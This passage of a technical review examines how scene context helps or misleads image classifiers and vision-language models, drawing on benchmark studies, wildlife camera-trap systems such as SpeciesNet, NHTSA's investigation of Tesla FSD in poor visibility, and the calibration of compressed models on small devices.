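Comparison with a weak feedforward network can easily make feedback look more useful than it is, as happened with an earlier network. In 2018, Wen and colleagues reported that a predictive coding network classified small pictures in 100 classes more accurately than its feedforward counterpart. Choksi and colleagues reran the code and found that slightly better training settings raised the feedforward network's accuracy from about 60% to 70%. Adding one extra kind of layer raised it to 72%, the same as the network with feedback.

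The same network performed at chance in its early steps and became accurate only near the end, because its training had scored only the final answer. When Choksi and colleagues scored every step instead, the network did well from the start and then hardly improved. CATNet gave the same result with a quite different design. Training the feedback to reconstruct pictures avoids both problems, since the forward pass already gives a reasonable answer and the feedback is trained for a separate task.

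Choksi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ernst, Triesch and Burwick in which recurrent connections helped a network discount whatever was covering part of an object. The evidence from monkeys in an earlier section suggests that extra layers can sometimes have a similar effect.

These feedback experiments show that a network can use its own later layers to clean up a noisy picture, but not whether it uses the scene to do so. The noise covered both the object and its surroundings, and the scene always matched the object.

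### Scenes that help and scenes that distract

Vision-language models learn from enormous numbers of objects in their usual places, though they have no special stream for context. The best ones now make few mistakes on clear, ordinary scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 scenes, half of them film stills of complicated social situations. The recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, almost never missed, misnamed or invented objects.

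Unusual scenes are harder for models. *ORIC* (2025) tested whether 18 models could tell if a given object was in a photograph, using objects that were present but unexpected in the scene and objects that were expected but absent. Models that did well on standard benchmarks overlooked objects that were present and reported seeing absent objects that would have suited the scene.

Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, varied both how clear the image was and how well an object fit the scene. They used an image generator to replace an object in a photograph, such as a laptop in an office, with objects related to the scene to varying degrees. In one office, the replacement was a large piece of ham. They then added noise to the object, the scene or both, and asked six models to name the object at a given position.

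On average across the models, hiding the scene made it easier to recognize objects that didn't belong there. When noise covered only the object, it affected the models' answers least if the object suited the scene. Merlo and colleagues conclude that a scene helps recognition when it matches the object and interferes when it doesn't.

Their detailed results for one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, are less consistent. The table shows its percentage accuracy with no noise and with the strongest noise. The last two rows are for VISIONS, a collection of photographs staged without an image generator.

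| | All clear | Only scene noisy | Only object noisy | Both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original object | 83.7 | 84.7 | 22.8 | 20.0 |
| Same kind of object, generated | 85.5 | 83.6 | 22.2 | 25.3 |
| Unrelated object, generated | 37.6 | 37.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Staged photo, object fits | 37.9 | 33.0 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Staged photo, object doesn't fit | 22.7 | 22.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The model named 84% of the original objects and 38% of the unrelated ones. The gap is just as large when noise covers the scene, so most of it must come from the objects themselves. The unrelated objects were perhaps less common, harder to name or badly drawn. To isolate the effect of the scene, the same objects need to appear in both kinds of scene.

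Comparing the last two columns shows how a clear scene affects accuracy on noisy objects. Matching scenes gave a small and inconsistent benefit. They raised accuracy by 3 points for original objects and 6 points for fitting objects in staged photographs, but lowered it by 3 points for generated objects of the same kind. For unrelated objects, a clear scene lowered accuracy from 3.0% to 0.7%. Wrong scenes therefore reduced this model's accuracy when the object was noisy but not when it was clear, as expected of a network that corrects from context.

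Merlo and colleagues also measured how close in meaning the model's answers were to the name of the scene. When noise covered the object, the model's correct answers were closer to the scene name, as they would be if the model were relying more on the object's surroundings. This is consistent with the model either guessing the object from the scene or using the scene to correct an unclear view of it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Junker and Zarrieß in which models used the scene to name objects that were completely hidden, so there was no view of the object to correct.

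### One model does better without the background

Whether a background helps also depends on the model. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested two models on 2,392 objects, shown either in their scenes or cut out on plain grey. LLaVA 1.5 identified more objects on grey (71%) than in their scenes (62%), while InternVL3.5 identified more in their scenes (91%) than on grey (76%).

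InternVL's 15-point gain is weaker evidence of correction than it seems. Each question offered eight answers, and the seven wrong ones were objects typical of seven other kinds of scene. A model that recognised a kitchen could pick the only kitchen object on the list without looking at the object in the picture. The experimenters didn't vary how clear the objects were or put them in scenes where they don't belong, so we can't tell from these results whether the model used the scene to correct its reading of the object or just chose the answer that usually goes with the scene.

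Each model also had to name the scene from the object alone. LLaVA chose the right scene out of eight for 42% of the objects it had misnamed, compared with 12.5% by chance. An object's features can evidently suggest a scene, such as a kitchen, even when the model can't name the object, and in principle the scene could then help the model name it. But LLaVA's chosen scene was a plausible place for the object it had named in only 62% of cases, compared with 84% for InternVL.

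Counting gives clearer evidence that models answer from habit. A model that recognises a bird may answer that it has two legs without counting them. *CounterCount* (2026) used pictures in which the number of parts was unusual, and blurred everything except the parts to be counted. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points across 16 models. Blurring removes information, so it can help only if the models had been using that information badly. The full effect of the habit may be larger than 4.3 points, because the blurred pictures still held some clues to what the animal was.

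### Looking again

People who are unsure what something is can step closer, look again or think about it. Networks can do versions of all three, but how much this helps depends on what made the picture unclear.

Zooming in helps if the picture contains detail that the network would otherwise lose when it shrinks the picture to its input size. CATNet and CRTNet both enlarge the object for this reason, although both are given a box marking where to zoom. Enlarging can't restore detail that blur has removed. If an animal is 20 pixels wide in the original file, enlarging it to 400 pixels adds no detail.

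Running the same computation for longer helps only if the network has been trained to use the later steps, as CATNet and the feedback networks show. Classifying the image again from a slightly shifted crop can undo the effect of some adversarial changes, as in the experiments by Crawford and colleagues. It should help much less with blur, because the shifted crop is just as blurred as the original.

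Reasoning before answering could help a model explicitly weigh evidence from the object against evidence from the scene. The extra steps could also make it more likely to settle on the usual answer, as with the model that concluded the cows were eating hay.

*When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash read words in 781 photographs where the surroundings suggested a different word from the one written. All three models gave the same answer for 474 photographs, and 18 of those shared answers were wrong. In 16 of the 18, the models had apparently read the word that the context suggested.

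A fourth model, Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, which reasons before it answers, caught none of the 18 errors and gave the same wrong answer every time. It also disagreed with 165 of the correct answers, so requiring all four models to agree raised the share of errors among the accepted answers from 3.8% to 5.8%. An extra model is of little use as a check when it tends to make the same mistakes as the others. However, 18 pictures is a small sample, and the three original models had already agreed on all of them, so these were mistakes that models are unusually prone to make.

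The study also shows four models the same words, clear or blurred, each with the scene visible or replaced by grey. The design is much like that of the test for objects, but it removes the scene instead of swapping in a matching one. A similar experiment on objects could compare a model's first answer with its answer after zooming or reasoning, and separately count the wrong answers it corrects and the right ones it changes to wrong ones.

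### What the training pictures would need

CATNet and CRTNet learned to use context by training on ordinary photographs, in which the scene nearly always matches the object. Such training does little to discourage a network from always following the scene. If 2% of the training pictures show a clear object in the wrong scene, a network that always follows the scene loses at most 2 percentage points of accuracy.

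An obvious remedy is to paste objects into random scenes during training, but this can go too far. Take the earlier example, in which 45% of dogs and 5% of cats are on leads, so that a lead favours dog by 9 to 1. Suppose there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a developer gives some of the animals a random background from the same collection, where 25% have leads. If a fifth of the animals get one, leads now appear with

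$$0.8\times45\%+0.2\times25\%=41\%$$

of dogs and 9% of cats, and the ratio falls from 9 to about 4.6. If half of them get one, it falls to 2.3. If all of them do, the lead says nothing, and a well-trained network will ignore it. Each swap makes the network less likely to call a sharp cat on a lead a dog, but it also makes the lead less useful for a blurred dog.

Blurring only the object, by a random amount, avoids this problem. The lead stays as informative as it is in the world, while the evidence from the animal varies from excellent to almost none. To get a low loss, the network has to learn how much weight to give each. Ordinary photographs already provide some of this variety because some objects in them are small, which may be why CATNet and CRTNet depend less on the scene when the object is large. A developer could combine random blur with a small number of swapped scenes, and keep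 a separate set of sharp objects in wrong scenes to test whether the network still relies on the scene when the object is clear.

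## Classifiers in use: wildlife cameras, driving and small devices

In everyday use, nobody controls how blurred an object is or how well it fits the scene. Wildlife cameras provide some of the best evidence of how classifiers perform in these conditions, because they photograph blurred animals every night and biologists check many of the pictures by hand.

### New places for wildlife cameras

A camera trap is a camera that biologists leave in one spot, where heat or movement sets it off. The animals in its pictures are often dark, blurred by their own movement, half hidden behind a bush or so close that only part of the body fits in the frame.

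Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as coyote and bird. They trained a convolutional network on pictures from even-numbered days at ten sites, then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same sites and on pictures from nine other sites. The table gives the percentage of errors when the network received the whole picture or only the part inside a box around the animal.

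| | Known sites, whole picture | New sites, whole picture | Known sites, animal only | New sites, animal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each picture alone | 19.1 | 41.0 | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| Most confident answer in the sequence | 17.7 | 34.5 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| Any answer in the sequence right | 14.9 | 28.7 | 5.5 | 12.1 |

The error rate more than doubled at new sites, although they were in the same region and had the same kinds of animal. The species also appeared in similar proportions overall, so a change in which ones were most common probably doesn't explain the increase.

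The background is a more likely cause. It hardly changes at any one camera, so a network can learn to associate a particular rock with bobcats. This shortcut works on odd days as well as even ones, but fails at the next camera. Cropping the picture to the animal cut the gap in error rate between known and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11, which fits this explanation, though cropping may also have helped by enlarging the animal and removing the need to find it. Even with cropping, the error rate was more than twice as high at new sites as at known ones, perhaps because lighting and camera angle also differ between sites.

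The cameras take up to five pictures, about a second apart. When one picture is too hard, biologists look at an easier one from the same sequence and flip between them to follow the animal. The second row of the table shows the results of a crude version of this method, which accepts the network's most confident answer from the sequence. This reduced errors on whole pictures at new sites from 41.0% to 34.5%.

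In the last row, a sequence counts as correct if the network got any of its pictures right. No real system could use this rule, because it requires knowing the right answer, but it shows how much the results could improve with better confidence estimates. In about 6% of the sequences at new sites, the network named the animal correctly in one picture but was more confident about a wrong answer in another.

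These error rates don't show whether people would do better on the same single pictures. Biologists chose the labels after seeing the whole sequence, so a picture that shows only a grey smear may still have the label "coyote".

### A month of earlier pictures

*Context R-CNN* (Beery, Wu and colleagues, 2019) extended the context from a few seconds to a month. Its network finds and labels the objects in one picture with the help of a memory bank of features from other pictures by the same camera. An attention step, similar to the weighted sum in CATNet, picks out the most relevant stored features and combines them with those of the current picture. The other pictures don't need labels, so the network can use the memory bank at a new site where no one has labelled any pictures yet.

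They tested the network on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of camera-trap pictures from the African savanna. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a network finds objects and labels them correctly. With up to a month of context, the network scored 17.9 points higher than a version that used single pictures, and 11.2 points higher than a network that applies its filters across several frames.

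The memory could help in at least two ways. A clear picture of a zebra at noon makes it more likely that a striped blur at dusk is also a zebra, and a dark shape that appears in the same place in every picture is probably a rock. But if zebras visit a waterhole every day, the memory could also lead the network to label a rare visitor "zebra". The overall score doesn't separate the memory's corrections from such mistakes. Testing the network on clear pictures of rare visitors would, and those pictures matter in practice because rare animals are often the ones biologists most want to find.

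### Ruling out species by place

A classifier used in another part of the world has to handle unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically" in a new region. They proposed using a general detector to find animals in any region and training a separate classifier to identify the local species from a small set of labelled pictures.

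Google's widely used SpeciesNet also combines a detector with a classifier (PyPI, *SpeciesNet*). It covers nearly 2,500 categories of mammals, birds and reptiles, according to Google's *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation*. Wildlife Insights, a platform for sharing camera-trap pictures, has used it since 2019, and Google made it open source in 2025. Such tools are in demand because some projects collect millions of pictures, which could take people decades to identify (Birch and Morris, 2026, *Where wild things roam*).

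SpeciesNet can also use the camera's location to rule out species that don't live there. Suppose a classifier gives a blurred spotted cat in Arizona a 50% chance of being a leopard, 40% a jaguar and 10% a bobcat. There are no wild leopards in the Americas, so an ideal observer would remove that option and scale up the other two in proportion, to 80% jaguar and 20% bobcat.

A strict filter goes further than Bayes' rule because it rules out unlisted species no matter how sharp the picture is. If a species has just spread into a new country, the filter will reject the correct answer until somebody updates the list. Biologists looking for new arrivals can turn the filter off in SpeciesNet.

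When SpeciesNet has low confidence in a species identification, it gives a broader label, such as "mammal" or just "animal". This avoids many wrong labels, but it often leaves biologists to identify the species themselves.

Definable, a website that summarises Google's material, reports that SpeciesNet detects animals in 99.4% of the pictures that contain them, and gives a figure of 83% at species level. The training set has more than 65 million pictures, and Wildlife Insights keeps adding pictures that people have checked. SpeciesNet should therefore do better at sites whose pictures are in the collection, so an average taken mostly from those sites would overstate how well it does at a new one. The average also doesn't show how well SpeciesNet does on blurred animals at night.

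Test sets for newer methods can leave out the hardest pictures too. *WildIng* (2026), which tries to make classifiers work across regions, uses pictures from the Serengeti and the American Southwest. The Serengeti pictures are crops from an automatic detector, and include only single animals detected with a confidence above 0.7. This excludes animals too blurred for the detector to find with that confidence, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifier handles them.

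### Driving in glare, fog and dust

Drivers can't wait for a clearer picture, so a car's software needs to detect poor visibility while there is still time to act. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does this. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It uses only cameras to detect other vehicles and pedestrians.

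NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, which Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters describe as a required step before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. NHTSA also planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

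FSD includes what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises the concern that both the original system and an updated version fail to do this. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

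These crashes are a more serious version of the failure in the fog experiments, where models misnamed objects with high confidence. The software fails to detect the vehicle ahead, and the driver gets no warning that its detection is unreliable.

Tesla began work on the update in June 2024. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed a way of processing the camera signal, called "direct photon-counting", that eliminates the effects of glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update to the detection system or which vehicles had it.

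Such a system can miss bad visibility or give false alarms, and reducing one kind of failure tends to increase the other. Suppose visibility is too poor in 1% of driving minutes, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 2% of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes, it gives 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. With about two false alarms for every correct one, drivers may start ignoring the alarms. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more fog.

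In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for the information needed to judge this trade-off, including how often two versions of the detector were right and wrong, how many training pictures showed fog, glare or dust, and what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking. The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer see properly, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

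NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December, the agency had apparently neither closed the investigation nor announced a recall. So far it has raised concerns about a possible defect but has not made a final decision that there is one.

### What crash records can't separate

The crashes show that failures to recognise poor visibility can have serious consequences on the road. But people also crash in fog, so nine crashes don't show whether FSD is better or worse than human drivers in those conditions. A fair comparison would need the distance each covered in similar visibility. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage with FSD on and off, but not for separate figures for fog or glare. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, so journeys with and without it may differ in other ways.

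Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from partly blacked-out federal records.

Two crashes involving Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, show how hard it can be to tell what part vision played. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board investigated both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In each crash, which happened at night in 2024, a Ford hit a stationary car at more than 70 miles an hour, and neither the driver nor the Ford braked or steered away. Three people died in the two crashes.

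In San Antonio, the Ford's driver was looking at the infotainment screen, and the driver of the stationary car was impaired by alcohol. In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver was impaired, was probably using a phone and was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB also concluded that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems likely could not handle the combination of a stationary car, highway speed and darkness. Removing any one of these causes might have prevented a crash, so neither crash shows clearly what the Ford's sensors could recognise.

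The two crashes allow a rough comparison with human drivers, because in each, another driver had come up behind the same stationary car moments before and swerved around it. Those drivers evidently had enough information to react, at least at the last moment, but they had a different view, and the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. Each swerve was also useful context for the Ford behind, since a car that suddenly changes lanes is often avoiding something, but neither Ford slowed down.

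### Compressed models for small devices

Phones, robots and cars often have too little memory for a large vision-language model, so developers use a smaller model or compress a large one by storing its weights less precisely. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a small model, SmolVLM2, which has 500 million weights, with a compressed one, Qwen2.5-VL, which has about 7.6 billion weights stored at 4 bits each. Both models answered 2,000 questions about photographs and wrote captions for another 2,000. They ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so the comparison didn't test the cameras or speed of small devices.

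Erol blurred 100 pictures that both models had originally got right, and each model still got 97 right. This doesn't show much about robustness, because pictures that both models get right are probably easy ones, and the blur was weak. Its nominal strength was σ = 2 pixels, but the filter was only 5 pixels wide, which cuts off the outer parts of the bell curve. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep about 57% of their contrast under this filter, compared with 29% under a full Gaussian blur of the same σ.

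Erol picked the pictures because the compressed version of Qwen got them right, so that version's score could only stay at 100 or fall. After blurring, it got 97 right. An uncompressed version got 97 right both before and after blurring. Erol takes this as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive to blur, but the way the pictures were picked could also explain the difference.

The study is more informative about the kinds of mistakes the models make, although these come from unblurred pictures. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 100 mistakes by each model on each task. The table shows percentages of the mistakes left after excluding errors of counting or position and those that fitted no category.

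| | SmolVLM2, questions | Qwen, questions | SmolVLM2, captions | Qwen, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the object | 26.4 | 27.8 | 46.6 | 17.2 |
| Right object, wrong detail | 69.4 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 82.8 |
| Usual answer for the scene | 4.2 | 20.4 | 0 | 0 |

The last row covers what Erol calls "prior bias", meaning answers that suit the kind of scene but not the picture. The larger model made more of these mistakes when answering questions, perhaps because it has learned more about what scenes usually contain. But the percentages represent only 11 answers by Qwen and three by SmolVLM2.

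GPT-4o also sorted the mistakes using only the question, the right answer and the model's answer, without the pictures. It could therefore identify a plausible guess but not the reason for it. For example, the answer "hay" for the grain-eating cows in the earlier blur experiment could have come from ignoring the picture or from mistaking the grain for hay. An experimenter could distinguish the two by removing the food from the picture and checking whether the model still answers "hay".

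Qwen's confidence did not help identify its mistakes. It averaged 99.9% on the questions, but only 55.6% of the answers were right, a calibration error of 0.44. Every answer had a confidence of at least 90%, so a device that flagged only answers below that level for help would have flagged none. SmolVLM2's confidence varied more, and its calibration error on the questions was smaller, at 0.23. On captions its confidence was far too low, averaging roughly 50% when Erol counted 92% of the captions as correct. That count was generous, because a caption needed to share only one word of three or more letters with the reference. Even so, a confidence threshold that suited SmolVLM2 on questions would have rejected many acceptable captions.
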